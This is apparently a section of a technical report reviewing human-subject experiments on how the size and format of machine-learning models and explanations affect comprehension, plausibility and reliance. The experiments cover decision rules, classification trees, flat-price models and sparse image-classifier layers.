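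The participants were business students with no experience of any of the formats. They classified cases, checked whether a model agreed with a statement, and judged whether two models were equivalent. Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensibility of Classification Trees*, report that larger models in this experiment also led to less accurate, slower and less confident answers. Lage's experiment may therefore have found no effect on accuracy because of its instructions and its selected participants, so we can't safely assume that longer rules only slow people down.

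Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) studied classification trees more closely in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* The reader of a tree starts at the top, answers a question such as "Does it have feathers?", follows the matching branch to the next question, and continues until reaching a leaf, which gives the class. The trees in the study sorted animals into classes such as mammals, birds and fish, and had between 3 and 11 leaves. The 69 respondents were data-mining experts, students and other IT specialists, and 52 of the 69 answered all 98 questions.

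The researchers varied the number of leaves, the number of branches at each question and the "question depth", which is the number of steps from the top of the tree to the deepest leaf the reader needs for the answer. Question depth had the strongest effect. When people classified animals, greater depth significantly increased response time in 13 of 18 comparisons and perceived difficulty in 16 of 18. More leaves also slowed people down, but only when the question wasn't trivial, because the rest of the tree hardly mattered if the answer was near the top.

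Tree structure again had little reliable effect on accuracy. Accuracy varied much more between tasks, from 98% for classifying an animal to 73% for finding an unusual property of a class, such as birds that cannot fly. The number of leaves mattered more for finding unusual properties than for the other tasks, because people had to search the whole tree.

When respondents rated 11 whole trees for comprehensibility, their average ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of leaves but only 0.57 with the depth of the tree. The number of leaves is a very good predictor of how hard people think a tree of this size is, but a weaker predictor of how long they will take to answer a particular question with it.

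Piltaver and colleagues also asked people to compare trees side by side, on a scale from −3 to 3. People preferred a tree with 4 leaves to one with 10 by an average of 1.9 points. They preferred a drawn tree to the same tree printed as plain text by 2.3, and meaningful names to meaningless ones by 1.5. The 2.3 is probably somewhat inflated, since respondents had used drawn trees in that style throughout the survey. Still, changes that left the model's size the same mattered about as much to people as removing six of its ten leaves.

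### Which size penalties have support

A designer who wants rules that people can apply quickly could train a model to minimise

error + a × lines + b × output terms + c × concepts + d × repetitions,

where the letters set the strength of each penalty. The experiments by Lage and Narayanan support making c larger than a, at least when the concepts are unfamiliar and the reader needs all of them. They don't tell the designer how much larger. A concept cost 1.4 to 2.2 times as much as a line in the earlier experiment and more than five times as much in the later one. For output terms even the order is uncertain, because an extra term cost more than an extra line in the later experiment and less in the earlier one.

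The case for penalising repetition is weak. One existing algorithm for learning decision sets penalises overlap between rules, which Lage and colleagues regard as equivalent to penalising repetition. They suggest that designers should concentrate on length and new concepts instead. Avoiding overlap can still be useful for other reasons, such as preventing two rules from giving conflicting outputs for the same case.

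A penalty on the total number of terms could slow people down, since it favours giving names to repeated concepts. Suppose the rules use a two-condition concept ten times. Writing it out each time takes 20 terms, while naming it takes 13: two conditions and a name in the definition, plus the name ten more times. But people in both experiments were faster without names. Each name appeared only twice in Lage's sets, so the experiments don't show whether a name used ten times would be worth the effort of learning it.

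For trees, the evidence favours a penalty on the steps that readers actually take. Suppose that two trees have four leaves each. In the balanced one, every leaf is two steps from the top. In the lopsided one, the leaves are one, two, three and three steps away, and they receive 80%, 10%, 5% and 5% of the cases. A reader of the lopsided tree takes

0.80 × 1 + 0.10 × 2 + 0.05 × 3 + 0.05 × 3 = 1.3

steps on average, compared with 2 for the balanced tree. Leaf count treats the two as equal, and a limit on maximum depth would favour the balanced one. Piltaver and colleagues recommend putting the most common and most important cases near the top. They tested a related measure, which adds up the number of branches at each step on the way to a leaf. Weighting each leaf by its share of the cases raised the measure's correlation with people's ratings from 0.90 to 0.94, a small gain on only 11 trees.

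All of these penalties are meant to make rules faster to use. There is much less evidence that they make rules more convincing, since Fürnkranz and colleagues found no strong preference for simple rules and, in some domains, a weak preference for longer ones.

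## Learned rules: when people find the longer one more plausible

Fürnkranz and colleagues took rules that algorithms had learned from real data, paired short ones with longer ones, and asked people online which was more plausible, meaning more convincing or acceptable. In one pair, the short rule classifies a mushroom as edible on one condition, that it smells of anise. The longer rule has four conditions: broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, a single ring and a brown spore print (the dust that falls from the cap). The anise rule is quicker to apply, but people may not find it more plausible.

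### Short rules and long rules for the same cases

The computer scientist Ryszard Michalski distinguished two kinds of rule in 1983. A discriminative rule contains just enough to tell one category from the others, such as "if an animal has a trunk, it is an elephant". A characteristic rule lists what a category's members have in common, such as "if an animal is an elephant, it is heavy, large and grey, with big ears, tusks and a trunk". The discriminative rule is enough to pick out the elephants in a zoo, but someone who had never seen an elephant would learn much more from the characteristic one.

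Most learning algorithms produce discriminative rules. A typical algorithm starts with a rule that has no conditions and therefore covers every case, then adds conditions one at a time. The usual scoring formula favours conditions that quickly exclude cases of the wrong class. An "inverted" version puts more weight on keeping cases of the right class. It produces longer rules that look more like characteristic ones, although they still predict the category from the properties.

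Fürnkranz and colleagues print the rules for poisonous mushrooms that each formula gives on the same data.

| | Usual formula | Inverted formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rules | 11 | 7 |
| Conditions in all the rules together | 13 | 35 |
| Poisonous mushrooms identified | 3,916 | 3,916 |
| Edible mushrooms wrongly included | 0 | 0 |
| Conditions in the first rule | 1 (foul odour) | 5 |
| Mushrooms covered by the first rule | 2,160 | 2,192 |

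The two sets of rules perform equally well on these data. The inverted formula gives fewer rules but more conditions, so which set is simpler depends on which of these is counted. The first rules of the two sets make a good pair for an experiment because they cover almost the same number of mushrooms but differ in length by four conditions.

The researchers made some pairs this way. For others, they used an algorithm that lists every sufficiently common and accurate rule with up to five conditions. They then paired rules that correctly classified at least one of the same cases. They kept pairs in which the rules covered a similar number of cases. Most of the rules were also equally accurate, except those about films.

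### What people preferred

Participants chose from five answers, which the researchers scored from +2 for a strong preference for Rule 1 to −2 for a strong preference for Rule 2. The instructions gave dictionary definitions of "plausible", such as "seeming reasonable or probable", and said participants did not have to check whether the rules were true. To take part, people had to pass a quiz that included pairs of rules that differed only in the order of their conditions, for which the right answer was "no preference".

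The researchers then compared these scores with the difference in length, using a measure called Kendall's tau. Take any two judgments. They are concordant if the one with the greater length advantage for Rule 1 also has the higher score for Rule 1, and discordant if it has the lower score. With C concordant and D discordant pairs of judgments, and no ties,

τ = (C − D) / (C + D).

Tau is 1 if people always favour the longer rule more strongly as the gap in length grows, −1 if they always favour the shorter rule more strongly as it grows, and 0 if length makes no difference. Without ties, a tau of 0.37 means that 68.5% of pairs are concordant and 31.5% are discordant. These percentages are only a rough guide here, because a five-point scale produces many ties.

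| Subject of the rules | Pairs of rules | Judgments | Participants | Tau | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 84 | 0.37 | below 0.001 |
| Quality of living in cities | 36 | 184 | 41 | 0.20 | 0.002 |
| Traffic accidents by country | 80 | 408 | 93 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Film ratings | 32 | 160 | 40 | −0.01 | 0.84 |

Across 158 pairs of rules and 1,002 judgments, people showed no sign of finding shorter rules more plausible. For mushrooms and cities, they leaned towards the longer rule. Fürnkranz and colleagues call these two correlations between length and plausibility "strong" when they report them, but in their abstract they call the preference "weak", which is a more accurate description of a correlation of 0.20.

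The mushroom result is less secure than its p-value suggests. The analysis treats every judgment as a separate data point, although one person could give several and each pair of mushroom rules received 25. The researchers defend this choice on the grounds that correlations between averages tend to be larger. That supports the size of tau, but it doesn't make the judgments independent. If people found "smells of anise" a silly reason to eat a mushroom, all 25 judgments of a pair containing that rule would still count as evidence about length. With only ten pairs, a few oddities like this could account for much of the correlation. The result for cities is smaller but rests on 36 pairs.

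Short and long rules also differed in content. The usual formula tends to produce rules with one telling property, such as odour, while the inverted one produces rules with several ordinary properties. People may have been reacting to which properties a rule contained rather than how many.

The researchers deliberately chose topics that laypeople could follow but not judge reliably. The results therefore describe readers who have to rely on common sense, as a loan applicant might, and may not hold for experts such as mycologists.

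### Misreading "and"

One possible reason for preferring longer rules is the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two claims together to be more likely than one of them alone. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated it in 1983 with a description of Linda, who had studied philosophy, worried about discrimination and taken part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked people whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second.

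This cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If 5 in 100 women like Linda are bank tellers and 4 of those 5 are feminists, the probability that Linda is a bank teller is 5%, and the probability that she is a feminist bank teller is 4%. Tversky and Kahneman argue that people make this mistake because they judge probability by resemblance, and Linda resembles a feminist much more than she resembles a bank teller.

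Rules are not exactly comparable to the Linda problem, because a rule with four conditions means only that a mushroom with those four properties is edible, not that a mushroom has all four. Adding a condition can't increase the number of mushrooms covered, but it can raise or lower the share of them that are edible. The longer rule can even be more likely to be true. If every mushroom that smells of anise is edible, then so is every mushroom that smells of anise and has broad gills, but the reverse doesn't follow. So a person who prefers a rule with an extra condition is not necessarily making the mistake people make in the Linda problem.

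A related error, misreading "and", fits the rules better. In ordinary English, "and" can join two groups as well as pick out their overlap. Someone who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party is inviting both groups, not only the colleagues who are also friends. A participant who read a rule about "European capitals and university cities" this way would think it covered more cities than a rule about European capitals, when it covers fewer.

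Fürnkranz and colleagues tested this by adding quiz questions in which one rule had conditions that could not both be true. To pass, people had to prefer the other rule. With these questions, the share who failed rose from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms.

Among participants who passed the harder quiz, tau for cities fell from 0.20 to −0.03, so the preference for longer rules disappeared. For mushrooms, tau fell only from 0.37 to 0.28 and remained significant. Misreading "and" could therefore explain the whole preference in the cities domain but not in the mushroom domain. But the quiz probably also removed careless participants, and it showed people the correct answers with explanations. Either could have changed the answers to the real questions, whatever participants had first thought "and" meant.

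### Accuracy and the number of cases behind it

The participants had not seen how accurate the rules were. In practice, software often displays two figures with a rule: its confidence, which is the share of matching cases that it classifies correctly, and its support, which is the number of cases behind it. For a third experiment, the researchers added both figures to the film rules. One pair read roughly as follows:

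- If a film is in English, it has a bad rating. (Correct for 518 of 995 films, or 52%.)
- If a film is in English and came out in 2010, it has a bad rating. (Correct for 29 of 55 films, or 53%.)

Without the figures, neither confidence nor support was related to people's preferences. With them, tau was 0.24 for confidence and −0.08 (not significantly different from zero) for support. People favoured the more accurate rule and ignored how many films it was based on.

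This can easily mislead them. By the usual formula, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points for 995 films and about 13 for 55 films. The true accuracy of the 2010 rule could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 66%, so its one-point lead is well within the margin of error. Longer rules tend to have higher confidence and lower support, because each extra condition fits the data more closely and leaves fewer cases. Showing both figures therefore probably pushes people towards longer rules, though the experiment measured only the effect of accuracy, not of length.

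### One convincing condition

A longer rule also has more chances to include something that sounds relevant. Fürnkranz and colleagues asked other participants how strongly single conditions would influence the outcome, and compared these ratings with the earlier preferences. For cities, people tended to prefer the rule whose conditions had the higher average relevance (tau 0.29), and preferences correlated about as strongly with the relevance of the best condition alone (0.31). For mushrooms, participants also rated whole properties, such as cap shape, without specifying their values. Preferences rose with the relevance of the best property (0.27) but fell slightly with the average relevance of the properties (−0.11).

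This pattern would produce a preference for long rules even if nobody cared about length. Suppose each condition has a 20% chance of striking a reader as a good reason. A rule with four conditions then has a 59% chance (1 − 0.8⁴) of containing at least one good reason, compared with 20% for a rule with one condition. If weak conditions do little harm, readers will usually prefer the longer rule.

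It would also explain why length made no difference for traffic accidents. The conditions there were mostly groups of countries with no obvious bearing on road safety. One rule predicted a low risk for Serbo-Croatian-speaking countries established in 2006. Adding another condition of that sort gives the reader no more reason to believe the rule. However, only 31 people rated whole mushroom properties, and the researchers did not check whether length still mattered after accounting for relevance.

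They also tested whether people favour conditions they recognise, using links between Wikipedia articles to estimate how well known each condition was. Recognition had no significant effect. In earlier work on cities, Paulheim had found that people trusted rules more when the conditions belonged together. They found a rule about European capitals of culture with many book publishers more acceptable than one about capitals of culture where many airlines had been founded. Both rules have two conditions, so counting conditions cannot distinguish them.

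### What doctors wanted

According to Fürnkranz and colleagues, Igor Kononenko reported in 1993 that medical experts rejected a decision-tree algorithm's rules as too short. The experts preferred explanations from a naive Bayes classifier, which treats each fact about a patient as a separate piece of evidence and adds up the results.

Kononenko's later overview, *Machine Learning for Medical Diagnosis*, includes one of these explanations, for a patient recovering from a broken hip. It comes from a variant of naive Bayes that can also treat two facts as a combination. The classifier correctly predicted no complications. Its explanation has 15 lines, and the five with the most weight are shown here.

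| Fact about the patient | Evidence for "no complications", in bits |
| --- | --- |
| Joint replacement, with anticoagulants | +0.63 |
| State of health before the injury: "other" | +0.52 |
| More than 10 days from injury to operation | +0.42 |
| Preventive antibiotics | −0.32 |
| Fracture of type Garden III | −0.30 |
| The other ten lines together | +0.03 |
| Total | +0.98 |

Each number is the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which a fact multiplies the probability of the outcome. A total of 0.98 bits means that the facts together multiply the original probability by 2^0.98, or about 1.97.

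Kononenko writes that physicians rated such explanations as very good and felt that the classifier worked much as they did, by weighing the evidence for and against a diagnosis. They also found decision trees easy to follow. But algorithms prune trees heavily to avoid overfitting, which leaves only a few facts on each path, and in many cases physicians felt that the pruned tree described the diagnosis poorly.

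A table like this is long but easy to read, because the reader can take one line at a time. It also shows the evidence against the prediction, which a path through a tree does not. The physicians may have liked that evidence, or the table's resemblance to their own reasoning, more than its length. Kononenko learned their views in discussions and doesn't report how many preferred each format, so this is useful testimony but weak evidence about length. He does list one clear advantage of trees, that they need fewer medical tests. Tests cost money and can harm patients, so a short rule may be worth having even if it doesn't aid understanding.

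Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (1997), in *Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases*, compared the length of rules with their agreement with medical knowledge. Their program learned lists of rules for detecting early dementia from patients' answers to standard memory tests. Some rules made no medical sense, such as one that classified patients as normal if they had more than five years of education and did *not* know the date or the name of a nearby street.

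The researchers therefore added a monotonicity constraint, which told the program which way each answer should count, so that it could use a mistake only as a sign of impairment. The constraint did not reduce accuracy, which was 90.7% with it and 90.6% without it. Two neurologists then rated, from 0 to 10, how willing they would be to follow each of 32 lists, half of them learned with the constraint.

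| | Neurologist 1 | Neurologist 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average rating without the constraint | 3.25 | 0.25 |
| Average rating with the constraint | 5.56 | 2.38 |
| Strength of correlation between rating and violations of medical knowledge | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| Strength of correlation between rating and number of conditions | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Strength of correlation between rating and number of rules | 0.28 | 0.01 |

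Both neurologists preferred the lists that agreed with medical knowledge, and a list's size predicted their ratings much less well. Neurologist 1 had worked on the project for about a year and knew its purpose. Neurologist 2 did not know the purpose, so those ratings are better evidence, and they also show a larger gap between how well violations of medical knowledge and size predicted the ratings. But the lists averaged only four to five conditions, so size had little chance to matter, and a list of forty might have lowered both neurologists' ratings.

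Pazzani and co-authors repeated the comparison in 2001, in *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts*, on data about dementia and the risk of intellectual disability. The constrained rules were again at least as accurate, and experts were on average more willing to use them. This supports the view that a rule's length matters little to readers unless the rule fits what they know.

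Prior knowledge may also determine whether people want more detail. In 2011, Allahyari and Lavesson asked 100 students to compare models on two subjects. Fürnkranz and colleagues report that the students found larger models more understandable for labour agreements, a subject they were expected to know something about, and smaller models more understandable for prescribing contact lenses, a subject they were not expected to know. Allahyari and Lavesson suggest that the extra steps helped people who could relate them to something familiar. The students judged how understandable the models seemed, so the results do not show that anyone could use the larger models better.

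With only two subjects, any other difference between them could have produced the reversal. The mushroom experiment also fits this explanation poorly, because few people know much about spore prints, yet mushrooms produced the strongest preference for longer rules.

### Should designers make rules longer?

It would be a mistake to lengthen rules just because people rate the longer ones as more plausible, since that would build readers' errors into the rules. For rules about cities, the preference vanished among people who had shown that they understood "and". For rules about films, people gave weight to small differences in accuracy without considering how few cases those differences were based on.

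The ratings would also be easy to game. Suppose an algorithm lengthens the anise rule with three properties that nearly all anise-scented mushrooms already have. The rule's predictions hardly change, but it looks more thorough and is more likely to include a condition that sounds right. The reader spends longer on it for no gain. If the rule is meant to explain another model that relies only on smell, it is also less faithful, because it lists three false reasons for the prediction.

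Still, the physicians' wish for more information seems reasonable. Extra properties let a reader notice when a case is unusual, such as a mushroom that smells of anise but looks wrong in every other respect. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a method by Gamberger and Lavrač (2003) that adds this information without lengthening the rule. It separately lists "supporting factors", which are properties the rule doesn't use but that are much more common in one class than in the other. Medical experts found rules more plausible with these factors added. Because the factors are listed separately, the reader can still see which conditions decide the case and which only tend to occur with it.

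## A price model with two features or eight

Shortening a model usually changes its predictions, so it can be hard to tell whether people are reacting to the shorter explanation or to the different output. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem by using two models that gave the same prices but used different numbers of features. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help. The researchers preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses in advance.

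### The same prices in four formats

Every participant saw eight features of each flat: bedrooms, bathrooms, floor area, total rooms, days on the market, maintenance fee, and distances to the subway and a school. One model used only bathrooms and floor area, and the other used all eight features. For each model, some participants saw the coefficients, which are the amounts the model adds or subtracts for each unit of a feature, while others saw only which features the model used. This made four groups, and the first two experiments had a fifth group with no model.

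Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) print the participants' instructions in an earlier version of the paper. They give the two-feature model as

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

For the eight-feature model, the researchers kept these three numbers and fitted coefficients for the other six features, which added very little. Both models explain 82% of the variation in sale prices. They rounded the predictions to the nearest $100,000 and chose ordinary flats for which the two models' rounded predictions matched. The coefficients are the whole model, so they are a faithful explanation of it.

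The formula gives reasonable prices for ordinary flats, but it adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are. These are its prices for four one-bedroom flats:

| Bathrooms | Square feet | Model's price | Sale price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 750 | $840,000 | $849,000 |
| 2 | 750 | $1,190,000 | $649,000 |
| 3 | 726 | $1,516,000 | Invented flat |
| 3 | 350 | $1,140,000 | Invented flat |

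The model would price the 726-square-foot flat at $816,000 if it had one bathroom. The two extra bathrooms add $700,000, which hardly anyone would pay for two more bathrooms in a one-bedroom flat that small. The researchers used this flat to test whether people would notice a large mistake.

### Predicting the model and following it

In Experiment 1, 1,250 people practised on ten flats and then priced twelve new ones, ending with the two-bathroom and three-bathroom flats. For each new flat, those with a model first guessed its prediction (a simulation task), then saw the prediction and estimated the sale price themselves. Experiment 2 repeated this with 750 people and prices divided by ten, in case New York prices had confused participants. The main results were the same.

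People were best at simulating the two-feature model with visible coefficients, as the researchers had expected, and worst at simulating the eight-feature model with visible coefficients. In Experiment 1, the average errors of these two groups differed by $129,000, for flats with an average sale price of $1.2 million.

The published test statistics let us estimate how much each change contributed to this gap. Showing the coefficients reduced simulation error by about $75,000 for the two-feature model but increased it by about $20,000 for the eight-feature one. When the coefficients were hidden, going from two features to eight added only about $35,000 to the error. Fewer features therefore helped mainly when people could see the coefficients, probably because they could do two multiplications in their heads but not eight.

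The researchers also expected people to follow the two-feature model with visible coefficients more closely than the eight-feature model with hidden ones. On ordinary flats, people did well to follow the model, since its estimates were better than their own. But the researchers found no significant difference in any of the first three experiments (p = 0.50, 0.63 and 0.38).

That comparison changes the number of features and the visibility of the coefficients at once, so opposite effects could cancel out. The paper's appendix tests them separately, with these p-values:

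| Outcome | Experiment | Number of features | Visible coefficients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulation error | 1 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| | 2 | below 0.001 | 0.006 |
| Distance from the model's price, ordinary flats | 1 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| | 2 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| | 3 | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| Distance from the model's price, three-bathroom flat | 1 | 0.29 | 0.003 |
| | 2 | 0.04 | below 0.001 |
| | 3 | 0.001 | 0.84 |

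The number of features had no significant effect on how closely people followed the model on ordinary flats. People who saw the model's coefficients made estimates slightly further from its prices in Experiment 1, and slightly closer in Experiment 3, than people who didn't see them.

Experiment 3, with 1,000 people, also measured weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from a first estimate towards the model's:

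weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's price − first estimate|.

Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a model's price of $1,000,000 and settles on $900,000 has moved halfway to the model's price, which is a weight of 0.5. The average weight was 0.64 in both groups that saw the coefficients and as low as 0.55 in the groups that did not. Showing the coefficients had a significant overall effect (p = 0.001), but the planned comparison was not significant.

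None of this made people's own estimates much more or less accurate. In Experiment 1, the accuracy of any two groups with a model differed by at most about $16,000, roughly 1% of the average price. People with a model did better on ordinary flats than people without one, but would have done better still by copying its prediction.

Participants in Experiment 1 were also more confident in the two-feature model with visible coefficients than in the eight-feature model with hidden ones, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale. This apparent gain in plausibility was small and did not recur in Experiment 2.

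### Failing to correct the price of the odd flat

A person who can see that the model adds $350,000 for each bathroom has the information needed to reject its price for the three-bathroom flat. But in Experiments 1 and 2, people who saw the coefficients stayed closer to the inflated price than people who did not, contrary to the researchers' intuition that seeing them would help. In Experiment 1, those who saw the two-feature formula estimated $1.48 million on average, almost the same as the model's rounded price of $1.5 million.

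Showing the coefficients did modest harm. The sums of squares in the appendix imply that visible coefficients kept people about $37,000 closer to the model's price in Experiment 1, where the extra bathrooms had added $700,000 to that price. In Experiment 2, the difference was about $6,700 on a price of $150,000. Hiding the coefficients therefore helped people correct only a small part of the model's mistake.

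The two-bathroom flat had a real sale price, so the researchers could also check how accurate people's estimates were. In both experiments, people with a model did worse on this flat than people without one, and those who saw coefficients did worse than those who did not.

In Experiment 3, showing people the coefficients no longer made them worse at correcting the model on either flat. Two changes to the procedure might explain this. Participants had already priced all twelve flats before they learned about the model, so they had probably looked more carefully at each one. They also had their own first estimate in front of them when they gave a final one, whereas in the earlier experiments they had seen their guess of the model's price. People's estimates tend to drift towards a number they have just seen, which is called anchoring. In the earlier experiments, someone who had used the formula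 correctly would have been looking at about $1.5 million, while people who couldn't see the formula tended to guess lower, apparently because they assumed the model would allow for the odd layout.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues therefore proposed that anchoring and information overload both contributed. They use "overload" to mean that the numbers on the screen distract people from the flat's unusual features, not that people run out of working memory.

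Experiment 4 tested this with 800 people, using only the two-feature model. Participants no longer guessed the price the model would predict, which removed that anchor. Some saw a red message that pointed out the flat's unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked them to take it into account.

As before, people who saw the coefficients stayed closer to the model's price on both three-bathroom flats when there was no message (p < 0.001 for each). The effect can therefore occur without people anchoring on a guess of the model's price. With the message, people corrected the model more, and the difference between those who saw the coefficients and those who didn't was no longer significant (p = 0.996 for the larger flat and 0.10 for the smaller).

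This fits the overload explanation but does not establish it. The message told people what was wrong and what to do about it, so it could have closed the gap whatever its cause. A formula with two coefficients is also not much to read. Perhaps people who saw the model's arithmetic took it as a justification for the price. The researchers recorded people's estimates but not what they looked at or thought, so the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

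Experiment 4 used only the two-feature model because the number of features had not seemed to have much effect on whether people caught mistakes. That is a fair reading of Experiment 1, but in Experiment 3 the number of features significantly affected how far people departed from the model's price for the three-bathroom flat. Experiment 4 therefore doesn't show whether a warning would work as well alongside eight coefficients.

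A small pilot for Experiment 3 suggests that people can also learn a model's mistakes. Participants priced each flat before seeing the model's price, but they had already seen the model used on earlier flats. Those who had seen the two-feature formula gave first estimates closer to the model's than the other groups did, probably because they had learned its price per bathroom. Knowing that price helps with ordinary flats, but it would lead people to the same wrong answer as the model for a flat with too many bathrooms.

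Still, visible coefficients can help someone who is looking for mistakes. The researchers saw that $350,000 was too much for an extra bathroom and used that to design the odd flats, which would have been much harder with a hidden model. For people who are pricing flats, as the participants were, rather than checking the formula, the researchers suggest flagging unusual cases, asking for an estimate before showing the model, and hiding the coefficients until someone asks for them.

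### Choosing the more accurate of two models

Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, tested whether short explanations help people recognise a good model. They showed 796 people pairs of models that predicted the nightly price of Airbnb listings. Each model came with a bar chart of its most important features, with 1 to 19 bars, and participants chose the model they thought would be more accurate on new listings. One model was trained on listings from New York and the other on listings from Los Angeles, and the correct answer was the one that did better in New York.

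The number of bars had no detectable effect on the log-odds of a correct choice (estimate 0.02, 95% interval −0.03 to 0.06). Dinu and colleagues contrast this with the flat-price experiments, where having fewer features was an advantage, and ask whether being easy to simulate is a good proxy for interpretability.

The results are compatible because the tasks were different. Simulating a model means doing its arithmetic, and every extra coefficient makes that harder. To judge whether a model is accurate, a person needs to notice something suspicious, such as a feature with far too much weight, which a single bar may or may not show. Dinu and colleagues also shortened only the chart, so a chart with three bars could describe a model with 19 features. In the flat-price experiments, the shorter model itself used only two features.

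The Airbnb experiment was also a weak test of length, because the explanations helped so little. People chose correctly 54.8% of the time with charts of random numbers and between 50.9% and 61.6% with the three real methods. In one condition, the two models' accuracy scores were 0.448 and 0.440, so there was almost no difference to detect. People did best, at 69.5%, where the scores were furthest apart, at 0.648 and 0.286. Participants also saw each model's error on the example listing, so some may have ignored the charts and picked the model with the smaller error.

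### When fuller explanations worked better

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues found in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (2013) that people understood a music recommender best when given the fullest explanations. They distinguish two aspects of what this report calls faithfulness. An explanation is sound if everything in it is true of the system, and complete if it covers the whole system.

The recommender found 15 listeners with similar taste, collected artists they liked, and used 100 decision trees to pick songs. To make explanations less sound, the researchers replaced the trees with one simpler tree or with a rule about one feature, such as loudness. To make them less complete, they showed fewer of the similar listeners and left out the system's confidence or a diagram of the whole process.

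Seventeen people without a background in computer science listened to up to eight recommended songs and explained why they thought the system had chosen each one. The researchers scored their understanding from 0 to 10, based on correct statements minus incorrect ones.

| Explanation | Understanding | Other results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High soundness, high completeness | Three of the four best scores | Most trust |
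| Low soundness, high completeness | Second-highest average | Least trust; best ratings for benefit relative to effort |
| High soundness, low completeness | Among the worst | High perceived effort |
| Medium on both | Mostly among the lowest | Lower ratings for benefit relative to effort |

A diagram of the whole process seemed to help participants make sense of the details, although Kulesza and colleagues had expected the fullest explanations to overwhelm people and the medium ones to be the best compromise. Some participants found the single-feature explanation, the shortest account of why a song was chosen, obviously inadequate. One couldn't understand why loudness kept coming up and nothing else did.

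Each group had only four or five people, so these differences are suggestive at best. The scoring also favours full explanations, because a person who has read more can make more correct statements. The sessions lasted up to two hours, and a researcher asked about every song, so participants had more reason to study the material than someone paid $2.50 to price flats online.

The extra material also differed in kind, because six more coefficients make a calculation longer, while a diagram of the process shows people how the parts fit together. Explanations with high soundness but without high completeness gave participants the detail of 100 trees with little context, and these explanations worked badly. Counting words or features would treat both additions as the same increase in length.

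### Experiments since 2024

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, tested visible and hidden models again in a preregistered experiment with 280 people who predicted hourly bike rentals. The model used six features, and half the participants saw graphs of how each feature affected its predictions. The table gives the results of showing the graphs.

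| | Graphs shown | Graphs hidden | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chose to rely on the model | 63.9% | 60.2% | 0.72 |
| Average error, in bikes | 108.8 | 115.9 | 0.09 |

Letting people adjust the model's prediction by up to 50 bikes had a much larger effect than the graphs, raising the share who relied on the model from 51.1% to 73.9%. The small effect of the graphs is consistent with the flat-price results, though the experiment did not vary the number of features or include a case designed to fool the model. Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed 1,289 people to reliably detect such a small effect on error, so they can't rule out a modest benefit.

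People's sense of understanding may not be a good guide either. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) describes an experiment on sales forecasting software in which participants who received no explanation of the model reported the highest understanding of it. Explanations may have made the others aware of how much they did not know.

*A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) compared explanations across tasks using simulated users. Sparse explanations were best for predicting the model's output under time pressure, but faithful ones did equally well without time pressure. Faithful explanations were best for detecting that a model used a forbidden feature, because a sparse one could leave out a small but real dependence on that feature. This matches the human results in one respect: an explanation that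 is good for predicting a model's output may not be good for finding its mistakes.

Coefficients may also be a poor format for many readers. In *Comparables XAI* (2026), which explains house valuations by comparison with similar houses, some of the less technical participants struggled with linear factors.

*Incremental XAI* (Bo, Hao and Lim, 2024) proposes keeping coefficients but adding detail only for unusual houses. A reader first learns that a bathroom adds $17,000 to the price of a typical house, and then that it adds another $51,000 in a large one. This could make an explanation more faithful without requiring people to learn a new formula for every house. It would not have helped with the three-bathroom flat, though, because that model added $350,000 for every bathroom in every flat, so there was no exception to report.

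## Image classifiers explained with few units or concepts

A model of flat prices uses features that people can name, such as the number of bathrooms. An image classifier turns pixels into the activations of many internal units, most of which have no obvious meaning. Its last layer works much like the price model. It computes a total for each class by multiplying every unit's activation by a weight and adding up the results, then predicts the class with the highest total. Researchers have tried to make this step understandable by letting each class use fewer units and by training the units to match named concepts.

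### Keeping a few units per class

ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, has 2,048 units feeding its last layer. ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, has 1,000 classes, so the layer has about two million weights. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, left the rest of the network alone and retrained this layer with an elastic-net penalty, which minimises

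error + λ · [α · (|w₁| + … + |w_d|) + (1 − α)/2 · (w₁² + … + w_d²)].

The sum of absolute values is the L1 penalty, which sets many weights to exactly zero. The sum of squares affects how weight is divided among units that carry the same information. Suppose two interchangeable units have a total weight of 1. The L1 penalty is the same however the weight is divided, but the squares add up to 1 if one unit has all the weight and 0.5 if each has half. The elastic net therefore tends to keep both units instead of dropping one arbitrarily. The number α sets the balance between the two sums, and λ sets the strength of the whole penalty.

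With 20 to 30 units per class, the network classified 72.2% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 74.0% for the original dense layer. Wong and colleagues also measured accuracy using only the units with the largest weights, and then using only the others. The first group had ten units for ImageNet and five for a language model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative.

| Task and last layer | All units | Top units only | Other units only |
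| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet, dense | 74.0% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
| ImageNet, sparse | 72.2% | 69.8% | 10.8% |
| Film reviews, dense | 91.5% | 53.1% | 91.3% |
| Film reviews, sparse | 90.4% | 90.4% | 50.9% |

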